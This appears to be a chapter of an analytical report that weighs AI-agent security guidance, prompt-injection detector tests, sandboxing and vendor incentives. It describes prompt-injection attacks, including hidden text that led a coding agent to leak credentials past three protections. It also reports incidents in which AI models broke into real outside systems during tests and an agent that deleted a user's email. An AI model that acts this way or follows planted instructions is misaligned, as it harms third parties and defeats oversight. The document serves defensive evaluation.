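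A database of AI harms, by contrast, presumably has more records of misinformation than of prompt injection. If 40% of its records concerned misinformation and 1% prompt injection (both invented figures), and the vulnerability records resembled the GitHub sample, misinformation would overtake prompt injection once the harm database supplied about a third of all records. The ranking would therefore depend on how many records the researchers took from each source, even if the underlying problems stayed the same.

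Classification is another source of error. If a supplier's email tricks the office assistant into sending out the price list, the incident is prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure. Shifat and colleagues gave 37 of their 100 advisories more than one label. Of the 18 that involved prompt injection, at least 13 also involved excessive agency or unsafe handling of the model's output. A classifier limited to one label per record could put most of the injections in other categories. Shifat's two annotators read every advisory and still sometimes disagreed. Their kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. ReversingLabs and Invicti report no error rate for OWASP's classifiers.

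Of these explanations, successful prevention has the least evidence, while the mix of databases and the labelling have the most because the GitHub sample shows how much each could matter.

Misinformation may instead have received few votes because some voters consider it a serious problem but not a security problem. Mend.io suggests that people in the field are used to thinking about attackers. If so, the gap comes more from the voters' profession than from sales interests. OWASP could test this by publishing the votes by occupation and employer. The voters could also be right despite the incident counts, because a chatbot's made-up reference and a stolen mailbox each count as one record.

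Shifat and colleagues also found no new class of coding weakness in AI software. The common flaws were old ones, such as programs that run commands hidden in their input, and about a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data. Advice written for agents concentrates on what is new about them, so a reader who follows only that advice could neglect ordinary software updates.

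### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a filing to NIST, looks for gaps in existing guidance by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office did best on the development and operation stages. The frameworks gave the least coverage to data leakage and to non-determinism, where an agent may respond differently to the same request.

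The scoring used a three-point scale, and Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2. Non-determinism averaged 1.231 and data leakage 1.340. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as that threshold suggests, at least 77% of the scores for non-determinism and 66% of those for data leakage were 1.

OWASP's 65.3% is less impressive than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. A framework that covered 65.3% of all the threats would have to cover at least that share in some category, so the two findings must define coverage differently. The 65.3% may include threats that a framework addresses only indirectly, though this isn't clear from the study's summary of its results.

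The list of threats is the study's main weakness. The researchers wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems, including a part on an Nvidia framework, then had generative AI propose threats to each component. This produced about 1,700 candidates, and one Nvidia-certified professional did the first review. Some entries overlap. For example, two describe interfaces that run tools without showing the user. The scoring doesn't account for how often a threat occurs or how much harm it does.

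The researchers also told the AI to explain how each threat differed from those in NIST's publications and related work. This made sense in a filing meant to tell NIST something new, but it excluded threats that existing documents already handle, so those documents were bound to score badly. It may also explain why the study finds data leakage neglected, although disclosure ranked second in both OWASP's vote and its incident data. The study counts only leaks specific to multi-agent systems.

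All three researchers belong to Crew Scaler, which Nguyen founded and which is applying for non-profit status. The filing promotes no security product, but a new organisation gains standing if it finds large gaps in other frameworks. Scoring by coverage also favours longer guides, and one that gave each of the 193 threats a single sentence would outscore one that explained the ten most common well.

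The finding on non-determinism has some outside support. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agent products. Nineteen raised the risk of inaccurate models, and eight raised the difficulty of reproducing what an agent did. Ten raised attacks on, or damage to, the systems and data an agent can reach. The interviews covered only one company and started from a prepared list of risks, but more developers raised ordinary unreliability than attacks, which is closer to OWASP's incidents than to its votes.

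### Harm without an attacker

An unreliable agent can do damage without being attacked, as OpenClaw did in Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic argued in its March filing that NIST's definitions miss such cases. NIST's standard definition of a security incident is an event that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". In Anthropic's example, an agent with no access to email finds a way to pass on a message through the calendar. The user has granted it calendar access, so it arguably has authority for everything it does.

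Anthropic supports this with a survey of NIST's documents. The incident response guide gives seven examples, and each begins with "an attacker". The guide to misuse excludes accidents. A 2024 draft on generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped them. Anthropic accepts that each of these decisions was reasonable for its document, but together they leave out the case where an agent works properly and still does harm.

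The textual evidence is convincing, but one of Anthropic's examples is not. An agent asked to delete last month's emails and those from one person deleted both sets, not just the emails that fit both descriptions. Most people would read the request the same way, so the agent followed its instruction. A mail system that keeps deleted messages for 30 days would help this user more than a new term for the failure. Anthropic also describes these as failures in which "nothing malfunctioned", a phrase that suits a company selling the agent but that a customer who had lost her mail might dispute.

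More serious cases followed that summer. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Pustozerova and colleagues mention a similar incident at OpenAI.

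These incidents fit NIST's old definition better than Anthropic's own examples do. The companies whose systems the models entered had not authorised anything, so the models clearly lacked lawful authority. But the definition had no way to describe the developer's position, since the intruder was the developer's own agent and no criminal was directing it. In October, NIST and its partners supplied the term "control incident" for this.

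The controls that vendors' guides put first would have done little to prevent these break-ins. The labs already knew which agents they were running and who owned them, so an inventory or identity register would have added no new information. Blocking the test systems from the internet would have prevented them, and the testers thought they had done so. The lesson for other sandbox users is to check that the boundary holds before relying on it.

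The incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents break into other companies' systems, because the labs had set these models hacking tasks, which nobody gives an office assistant. The disclosures also came too late to have much effect on OWASP's figures, which it published in early August.

Reporting systems may continue to separate attacks from cases where an agent causes harm on its own. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security reports are based on the assumption that there is a malicious attacker and that the operator of the attacked system is the victim. With help from 23 experts, they worked out what a report on an agent incident should contain, such as the agent's memory, tools and level of autonomy. But they limit the proposal to security incidents and suggest only in passing that their way of describing an agent could also be used when the agent itself caused the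 harm. If databases keep the two kinds of cases separate, anyone who counts only security incidents will underestimate how often agents do harm on their own.

### Which risks guidance neglects

Calling a risk neglected requires evidence that it causes harm and separate evidence that guidance overlooks it. The table summarizes the evidence on both points for six candidate risks.

| Candidate | Does it do harm? | Does guidance pass over it? |
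| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe defaults | Flaws shown, harm suspected | Partly shown |
| Dependence on one supplier | Suspected | Suspected |
| The supplier's own access to data | Suspected | Suspected |
| New exposure from security tools | Suspected | Shown for one OWASP guide |
| Harm to third parties | Shown | Partly shown |
| The choice not to deploy | Incident records can't show it | Shown for vendors, but not for agencies |

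**Unsafe defaults.** Anthropic told NIST that companies building tools for agents are rewarded for shipping fast and connecting broadly, much like the software platforms Anderson described 25 years ago. It said the results include configurations that grant far more access than a task requires. In the GitHub sample, six of the supply-chain advisories concerned important functions that anyone could use without logging in, though an advisory proves only that a vulnerability existed, not that it harmed anyone. Vendors write about bad settings, but they mostly tell customers to fix them. Anthropic asks NIST to define "secure-by-default" for tool developers, but in that passage it doesn't ask for a definition for makers of models and agents.

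**Dependence on one supplier.** Mend.io argues that a model's maker shouldn't also check the model's output, because a checker from the same family will share its blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking and offers no measurements to support this claim. The idea is still plausible, and it applies to products such as Anthropic's auto mode, where one Anthropic model checks another. Suppose two checkers each miss 17% of an agent's harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action about 3% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, that figure will be 17%. Testing checkers from the same company and from different companies on the same harmful actions would show where real products fall between 3% and 17%.

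**The supplier's own access to data.** To answer an email, the office assistant has to send the email's contents to the company that runs the model. Infosecurity Magazine describes OWASP's entry on disclosure as covering data that escapes through an "unauthorized channel", but the customer has agreed to this one. Anthropic warns NIST that a company hosting a tool remotely could change the tool after a customer approves it and start collecting conversations. Customers can't inspect a remotely hosted model either, so the same concern could apply to Anthropic. But none of the 2026 incidents described here involved a supplier misusing its access, and contracts or data retention rules may be enough to prevent such misuse.

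**Security tools can create new exposure.** A tool that watches an agent may read everything the agent reads, and it can also interfere with the agent's work. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) notes that OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems doesn't cover threats from active monitoring. If a monitor cleans up or rewords the messages between agents, it may remove context that they need. For example, a filter might delete "don't quote prices before Friday" from a colleague's note because it looks like a planted instruction, and the assistant might then quote the prices on Wednesday. The experts that Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the systems that collect them. These are warnings from specialists, without a documented case.

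**Harm to third parties.** The summer's break-ins show that third parties do get harmed. The evidence that guidance neglects this harm is more limited. The IBM developers put product and business risks, such as poor performance or losing users, ahead of end users' privacy and the loss of jobs. They were also more reluctant to deal with risks they saw as outside their responsibilities. End users are not quite third parties, and developers' priorities are not published guidance, but the people who write a vendor's guide probably face similar pressures. Security reporting also assumes that the operator is the victim, which suggests the same neglect. The agencies' October practices are an exception, since one covers coordinating with affected parties.

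**The choice not to deploy.** Security vendors' guides rarely mention the option of not deploying an agent, but *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six agencies, does. The IBM developers often went partway, reducing risk by limiting an agent's autonomy or giving it simpler goals, although they hesitated over measures that made the product less valuable. One had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, and admitted that the extra flexibility came "at a cost of repeatability". The keyword search was still an option for anyone who needed the same answer every time.

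Incident records aren't enough to decide whether a company should make that choice, because they don't cover tasks that nobody gave to an agent or the mistakes an employee would have made in the agent's place. A company could learn more by giving the same 200 supplier emails to the AI office assistant and to an employee, then counting the wrong replies and leaked prices from each.

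## Whether recommended controls work when others test them

Outsiders can check a claim that a filter stops 95% of attacks, though they can't disprove a claim that every agent needs one. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers who don't sell guardrails tested how well filters work. Most tested detectors, which are models that scan text for prompt injection before an agent acts on it. Many detectors are free to download, so anyone can test them. Outside tests of paid products are rarer.

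### A detector and the test it had trained for

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen downloadable detectors on the kind of text an agent reads. The text came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two public collections of simulated tasks such as paying a bill or changing an order. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved what the tools returned. This text contained no planted attacks, so any alarm was false. Liu then planted known attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every output that had changed as injected.

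A detector gives each text a score and flags anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so Liu compared the detectors at the threshold where each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text.

At that setting, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public set of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, using only half of its attacks. Liu tested it on the other half, which is normal practice. But both halves came from the same source and were planted in the same kinds of document, so the test closely resembled the training.

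This gap can arise without a sales motive. PIGuard is free, and Liu found the overlap because its developers published its training data. Only two of the fifteen detectors had public training data that Liu could check.

An independent tester made the same mistake. Liu describes a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai used BIPIA to test nine open guardrails and concluded that PIGuard was effective against injections hidden in content. Detector developers also tend to report accuracy on collections of prompts and documents, often including BIPIA. These figures can be accurate but still be weak evidence of what happens inside an agent.

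Some detectors did well. One from Horizon Labs, trained on text that resembles tool output, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of the τ-bench attacks. At its normal setting, it wrongly flagged 0.0% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. Liu found no overlap between these tests and the parts of the detector's training data that could contain agent attacks. A vendor's advice to use a detector with an agent may therefore be good if the detector was built for that job.

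### Why outside results disagree

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who don't sell guardrails, compared 33 filters and general-purpose models from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. The UK's AI Security Institute helped fund the work. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the prompt injections in two datasets with few false alarms, a very different result from Liu's. Both datasets were public before PIGuard came out, so its developers could have trained on them.

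Two other comparisons come from researchers who propose their own detectors, and so gain if existing ones look weak. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors on attacks from sources they hadn't trained on. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a tool called LLM Guard on several test sets, including one that mixed real attacks with harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

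| Detector | Outside test | Attacks caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | Waibl and colleagues, public injection sets | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard | Liu, AgentDojo | 2.1% | 1% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, public injection sets | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | *When Benchmarks Lie*, injections hidden in content | 8% | 4.2% |
| deepset's detector | *When Benchmarks Lie* | 99.8% | 82.4% |
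| LLM Guard | *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, lookalike prompts | 0% | 1% |

LLM Guard had looked much better a year earlier in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), a comparison of three tools. It caught every attack but also raised the most false alarms. An advertisement could truthfully quote the perfect score and leave out the false alarms. Deepset's 99.8% is even less informative, because a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

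Much of the remaining difference in results comes from the choice of test text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten guardrail models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts, which suggests that some models had been trained on the public tests. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on legal contracts with planted instructions and judged none of them usable. None beat a simple list of text patterns on both detection and false alarms. Horizon Labs' detector came out ahead on one measure, but it was mostly reacting to any edit to the contract, hostile or not.

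Testers can also bias a test by accident. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their harmful requests with a Mistral model, and a small model from the same company scored highest at detecting them, at about 97%. After they had another model reword those requests, its score fell to 94% and the other scores hardly changed. They also point to a public ranking of 24 guardrails, the AI Guardrails Index, whose publisher sells guardrails and lists its own products at the top of most categories.

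Test results also go out of date with each new version of a detector. ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs in version 1 and 30.1% in version 2, while the rate for Meta's Prompt Guard fell from 31.9% to less than 1%. When a general-purpose model does the checking, results also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, four wordings caught from 11% to 93% of hidden injections, with false alarms rising from 1.4% to 18.9%.

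All these tests used attacks fixed in advance. Liu cites earlier research in which defences that did well against fixed attacks failed once attackers adapted to them, and therefore treats the detection figures as upper limits. The false-alarm figures are more reliable because they don't depend on the attacker. In its own agent tests, NIST supplemented the fixed set with new attacks developed with the UK institute.

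### A month of documents

Perplexity warned NIST that false alarms far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose an ordinary company's AI assistants read 100,000 emails and files a month (5,000 on each of 20 working days), and 100 of them contain planted instructions. Each row applies one pair of rates measured in the tests to this example.

| Rates used | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
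| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lakera Guard, from Waibl and colleagues | 96 | 4 | 14,386 |
| PIGuard, from Waibl and colleagues | 92 | 8 | 300 |
| PIGuard on AgentDojo, from Liu | 2 | 98 | 999 |

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate but would be the hardest to use. Only about one alarm in 150 would be real, and an employee who spent 30 seconds checking each alarm would need six hours a day. If the assistants discarded everything the filter flagged, they would lose one legitimate document in seven.

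PIGuard would be much more practical if the company's documents resembled the public injection sets, since almost a quarter of its alarms would be real. If they resembled AgentDojo, it would miss nearly every attack. The company might not find out, because a missed attack doesn't raise an alarm. (The real false-alarm rate on business email could be higher or lower than in any of these tests.)

False alarms add up within a task as well. If a filter wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless documents, and a task involves reading *k* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

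1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ,

assuming that the alarms are independent. At 14.4% and five documents, that is 54%. False alarms tend to cluster in practice, but Liu's direct count was still high. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present, and PIGuard 59.8%. In one task the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned a short confirmation that the password had been updated, and PIGuard gave it the highest possible score for an injection.

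When Liu removed the field names that AgentDojo puts around each piece of data, PIGuard's false alarm rate at its normal setting fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. The change made little difference in the stricter comparison, where PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks.

### What developers disclose

Buyers could rely less on outside researchers if developers published full tests of the agents they sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such tests in public documents about 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025.

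| What they looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as on the model inside it | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They come from three of the largest AI companies. The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations for only these four.

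A report on the model can't replace a report on the agent, because much of the risk comes from the tools, memory and permissions developers add. Makers of business agents mostly offered compliance certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm ran penetration tests on its Breeze agents, but it gives no method or results.

Missing information doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Staufer and colleagues gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company with good results could easily have reported them then, though it may have had legal reasons to keep them private. The figures are nearly a year old and cover agents rather than security products.

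The gap may be wider for security products. Agent Security Index, an online directory unrelated to Staufer's, lists 102 tools and checks each entry against the vendor's own website. In November 2026, all 17 of its entries for prompt-injection filters were labeled "Lab: pending", including the entry for LLM Guard, whose developers had stopped maintaining it in July.

### Controls that need no special product

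Operating systems have had to contain untrustworthy programs for decades, and their methods are public. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of those methods four popular open-source agents use. It compares the model to a user who might be tricked at any time, so the software around the model has to stay safe whatever the model does.

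Pirch and colleagues chose OpenClaw, the agent that began deleting Summer Yue's email, and three similar agents. IronClaw's developers prioritize security, Nanobot's keep the code small, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper. Each of the four agents had only some of the nine mechanisms the researchers checked for.

| Mechanism | What it means for an agent | What the four agents did |
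| --- | --- | --- |
| Process isolation | Each tool sees only the data it needs | None attempted it |
| Sandboxing | The agent can reach only part of the computer | NemoClaw confines the whole agent, IronClaw only some tools, and OpenClaw nothing by default |
| Application privileges | A weather tool can't read email | Limited at best; IronClaw has four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | Tools can contact only approved addresses | NemoClaw filters all traffic, and IronClaw filters some tools |
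| A small trusted core | There is less powerful code to check | Nanobot's main loop is under 6,000 lines |
| Protected logs | The agent can't rewrite its own history | Most logs were open to tampering |

The other three are a narrow, fixed interface for tools, programming languages that prevent certain memory errors, and a barrier between data and instructions. Nobody can yet build that barrier reliably for language models.

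None of the four agents withstood every attack that Pirch and colleagues tried, but correctly built sandboxes blocked all the attacks they were meant to stop. A sandbox doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it, so it avoids the problem that made PIGuard's results swing from 92% to 2%. Owners can sometimes add these protections without waiting for the agent's maker. NemoClaw, for example, adds them without changing OpenClaw's own code.

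This is good evidence for isolation, with some limits. Pirch and colleagues designed their attacks around the mechanisms they were studying, and as security researchers they already expected lessons from operating systems to carry over. IronClaw resisted more attacks partly because it had fewer features to attack. Pirch and colleagues also didn't count the legitimate tasks that each restriction would prevent, a loss that Liu measured for detectors. A sandboxed office assistant may be safe but unable to do its job if it can't open a supplier's website.

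A free control can also take skilled work. Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings wherever possible and found that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system. A small company without that knowledge might reasonably pay someone to set up the sandbox. Pirch and colleagues, like Hayum and colleagues, would rather have developers ship secure defaults.

### Rules for testing the products

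Antivirus companies argued for years about what counted as a fair test, and some of the people involved have now written rules for agent security. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a non-profit association of security vendors and test laboratories. In 2022 it had more than 60 member organisations, which elect its board. Vendors can't make major decisions without the approval of the tester members.

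AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), released in draft on 18 June, lists 14 contributors besides the working group's administrators. By a rough count, six worked for companies that sell security products, including three at Gen Digital, and six worked for testing firms. One was an individual member, and one came from Venak Security, which is harder to classify. None came from a company whose main business is using agents rather than protecting or testing them. Luis Corrons, a contributor from Gen Digital, has chaired or co-chaired AMTSO since 2020.

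AMTSO (2026) said the group had worked "at speed" and invited comments from the public as well as members. The comment period ended on 20 July, and AMTSO's *Documents* page gives 2 September as the adoption date.

The draft would prevent several of the problems in the tests above. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a product stops a supplier's email from making the office assistant send out the price list. The tester first runs the attack with the product switched off, to confirm that the assistant sends the list. If the model refuses without the product's help, the product gets no credit. If the product raises an alarm but the email still goes out, the tester records a detection, not a prevention. Testers also report false alarms separately from attack results, repeat runs when the agent behaves unpredictably, and disclose where their test cases came from. If vendors supply cases, no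 single vendor's cases should dominate.

Other parts of the draft are more favorable to vendors. A request for user approval can count as prevention, although paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The draft does call for testers to separate automatic blocking from user approval, and to describe whether the prompt gives the user enough information to decide sensibly. A buyer should look for that breakdown before trusting a single prevention score.

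The draft also tells testers not to tailor a set of attacks too closely to one vendor's design. That makes comparisons between products fairer, but an attacker who knew which product a company used would tailor attacks to it. A tester could therefore follow the guidelines and still overstate how well a product would resist such an attacker.

Slow attacks may go untested for longer. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions, such as a false instruction that sits in an agent's memory for weeks. Chu sorted the papers alone, so another reader might have classified some differently. AMTSO's draft covers attacks on memory but suggests leaving them to supplementary tests until AMTSO members agree on a common method. Until then, buyers will have little basis for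 comparing products that claim to stop such attacks.

It is sensible to test only attacks that work without the product, but this limits what a buyer can learn from the results. If the office assistant has no "send" function, an attack can't email out the price list, so the tester would normally drop that attack. A product's score therefore comes from agents that still have the risky tool. To find out what the product adds once the tool is removed, an owner would have to rerun the test on the restricted agent.

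## How a practitioner can test a piece of guidance

Someone who has to secure an AI office assistant usually has one guide and perhaps an afternoon, so she can't measure product match, which takes dozens of documents, or test a guardrail, which takes a laboratory. She can use the seven steps in the table to decide which parts of the guide to rely on and which to check first. The steps can't show that the advice is wrong, and a careful marketer can write a guide that passes most of them.

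| Step | What a false alarm looks like | How a careful marketer could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find what the author sells and who paid | The author has an interest, as almost every author does, and the advice is right | Publish through a non-profit that sells nothing |
| 2. Replace each named product with a generic control | The author named a product only as an example | Name no product, but describe a control that only one company sells |
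| 3. List the risks the author's product creates and look for them | The author covered the missing risk in another document | Give every risk a sentence, and give advice on only some |
| 4. Note who bears the cost of each control | The people given the work are the only ones who can do it | Call security a shared responsibility |
| 5. Look for statements against interest | A short document had little room for admissions | Admit a flaw that every competitor shares |
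| 6. Trace each claim to its evidence | The author cites itself on a matter only it knows about | Cite a respected source for slightly more than it found |
| 7. Compare with an author whose interest runs the other way | The two authors wrote for different readers | Pick an extreme opponent and look moderate |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an 11-page brief dated 3 June 2026, is a good document to practise on because AI developers fund the Forum and the brief divides duties among developers, the deployers who offer agents to users, and users.

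### Who paid, and who has control

The first step should cover who controlled the work as well as who funded it, because in medical trials a funder's influence seemed to matter more than its money.

The Frontier Model Forum has no products. Its member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to its page *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four had titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. The Forum's revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, which is very little for companies of this size, so the board seats probably matter more than the fees.

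All six companies build AI models and agents, so they gain when readers deploy more agents and lose when a customer blames the model for a failure. The brief doesn't mention the fees or the board, so readers have to look them up.

The Forum also states that it doesn't lobby, but its *Publications* page lists testimony for a House hearing on AI security on 4 June, the day after the brief came out. Legislators may therefore have been among the brief's intended readers. The first step shows a clear interest, through control as well as funding.

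### Taking out the product names

Cognition's advice to NIST shows why the second step is useful. Its argument for virtual machines still holds without Devin, but its advice against building them in-house does not.

In the main text of its brief, the Forum names two technologies that came from its members, and it mentions most of their products only in footnotes. One of the two technologies is CaMeL, which turns a user's request into code and tracks where each piece of data came from. The advice stays the same if that description replaces the name, and Hayum and colleagues recommended much the same design.

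The other is MCP, the protocol that Anthropic created and later gave away. The Frontier Model Forum writes that such standards include controls for allowing or refusing each tool, and for granting access only once. Its footnote cites a help page for Anthropic's own apps. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) quotes an admission in the protocol's documentation that MCP can't enforce its security principles "at the protocol level", and reports that some products built on MCP have no way to record a user's approvals. The controls the Forum describes therefore belong to particular products, and a company that bought a different MCP product because of the Forum's claim might not get them.

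A generic control also needs a closer look before it passes. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter whose writer spent almost ten years selling security tools, describes a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding agent. An online guide contained instructions in one-point type, and the agent followed them and leaked credentials and private code. Antigravity had three relevant protections:

- a rule against reading certain files, which the agent avoided by printing them in the terminal;
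- human approval, which was set to let the agent decide when to ask;
- a list of permitted websites, which included the attacker's collection site by default.

Removing product names would have left both "restrict file access" and "require approval" intact. The newsletter therefore suggests asking which part of Willison's dangerous combination a control removes (private data, untrusted content or outside communication) and whether a fixed rule or another model enforces it. Apart from its sentence on MCP, the Forum's brief passes this second step. It separates fixed controls from those that depend on a model's judgement, and recommends limits that nobody can override by changing what the model reads.

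### The risks its members create

Guides from companies that make models and agents often leave out unsafe defaults and the company's own access to data. It helps to list the risks before reading a guide, because a confident author can make the risks she chose look like the only ones.

| Risk | Who raised it elsewhere | Treatment in the Forum's brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Nearly everyone | Discussed at length |
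| An agent exceeds its instructions without any attacker | Anthropic | Named in the introduction, then mostly set aside |
| Poisoned training data | The Forum, in March | Absent |
| Unsafe defaults | Hayum and colleagues | Absent |
| An agent that deceives its operators | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Absent |
| Many agents fail together because they share a model | Future of Life Institute | Absent |
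| The developer's own access to customers' data | Anthropic, about companies that host tools | Absent, apart from a remark on monitoring and privacy |

In the second and most revealing row, the Frontier Model Forum begins by calling misaligned actions the chief challenge, and it includes errors that build up with no attacker involved. But all three threats it then explains require an attacker, and it says its advice "may also be relevant" to accidents. Anthropic, a Forum member, had told NIST in March that existing guidance neglected such accidents, so the Forum almost certainly knew about them.

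A practitioner can also compare the June brief with the Frontier Model Forum's March letter to NIST, which has the same author and funders. The letter listed four main concerns, including poisoned training data and unsafe configuration, but neither is among the brief's main threats. Only a model's developer can keep bad data out of its training, so leaving poisoned data off the list draws some attention away from the Forum's members. Leaving out unsafe configuration benefits them less clearly, since the letter mostly blamed that problem on how people deploy agents.

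Some of the brief's gaps shouldn't count against it. It has no section on reporting incidents, but three weeks earlier the Frontier Model Forum had published a separate brief on that subject, in which it argued that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are different tools that need different designs. The June brief also couldn't have covered the summer's break-ins, because the AI companies didn't begin disclosing them until late July. But it still omits too many of the developers' own risks to pass the third step.

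### Who does the work

In the fourth step, the reader can go through a guide's controls one at a time and write down who has to carry out each one. This step is based on Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud, in which banks that didn't have to pay for fraud grew careless about it.

The Frontier Model Forum asks deployers to sandbox agents, restrict their access, monitor them, check inputs and outputs, and keep audit logs where appropriate. An auditor could check all five. The Forum expects developers to anticipate how people will use their models, assess general risks, collaborate with others, and keep working on defences. It would be hard to show that a developer had failed to do any of these.

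The brief describes many safeguards that developers have built, such as classifiers, directories of vetted tools and a mode in which the agent browses without the user's logins. But it presents them as what "some developers" do. Deployers are the only group that the brief specifically says "should" do something, which is to weigh security against usability.

The Forum points out that the damage from a failure depends on the permissions users have granted. This is true, but it leaves out who chose the permissions the agent started with. The Forum describes websites and merchants, which may never have chosen to deal with agents, as parties that may be able to detect what an agent is authorized to do.

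A rough calculation can show whether the work is in the wrong place. Suppose a developer ships an office assistant that can email anyone, and each of its 10,000 customers needs two hours to restrict it. That costs 20,000 hours. If the assistant could email only colleagues by default, the developer might spend 500 hours on the change, and the 30% of customers who needed outside email would spend two hours each on allowing it. The total would be 6,500 hours. If 95% of customers needed outside email, it would be 19,500, and the change would save almost nothing. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the customers who would never get round to restricting the assistant at all.)

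The division of work is partly reasonable. A developer can't know which folders a particular employee needs, and the Forum's members are deployers themselves when they run their own agents. But the guidance does poorly on the fourth step, because it gives a customer that builds on a member's model a detailed list of its own duties and very little it could hold the developer to.

### Admissions that cost something

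An admission is more credible when it would lose the author a sale. The Frontier Model Forum makes several. It writes that security "should not rely on detection alone", although its members Meta, Google and Microsoft publish or sell detectors. It relays a proposal to forbid agents from having all three parts of Willison's combination, at least for riskier uses. For an email agent, it suggests reading mail only from trusted senders, opening less of the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients. These restrictions are free and make its members' products less useful.

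The Forum also says that approval prompts may give only an "illusion of oversight" when users click through them. The Forum is slightly more cautious than Hayum and colleagues, who stated this as fact, but it still casts doubt on a safeguard that its members' agents rely on.

The Frontier Model Forum's wording has become milder since March, when it told NIST that prompt injection was "currently unsolved". Its June brief calls prompt injection a "technically complex challenge" on which research is "still maturing", and twice includes the same sentence about the industry "actively pursuing" defences. Someone who read only the brief might expect a solution fairly soon. But the brief passes the fifth step, because nothing in it contradicts the earlier admission and its practical advice assumes that injections will sometimes succeed.

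### From the claim to its evidence

A practitioner is unlikely to check all 30 of the brief's footnotes, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would cost the reader money or shift blame from one party to another. Publications misrepresent their sources often enough to justify the effort. Superblocks, for example, cited OWASP's incident data to support the opposite of what the data showed about prompt injection.

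At least 12 of the 30 footnotes name a Frontier Model Forum member or one of its products. Others cite work by members' researchers without naming the company, such as the 2024 OpenAI paper on teaching models which instructions to put first. Citing members is often reasonable, because OpenAI is usually the best source for what OpenAI does. The more serious problem is that the footnotes mostly show only that a control exists. The Forum writes that classifiers and similar controls "can help reduce attacker success rates", but gives no figure for how often any of the controls works. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two think tanks that answered NIST had cited research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90% of the time.

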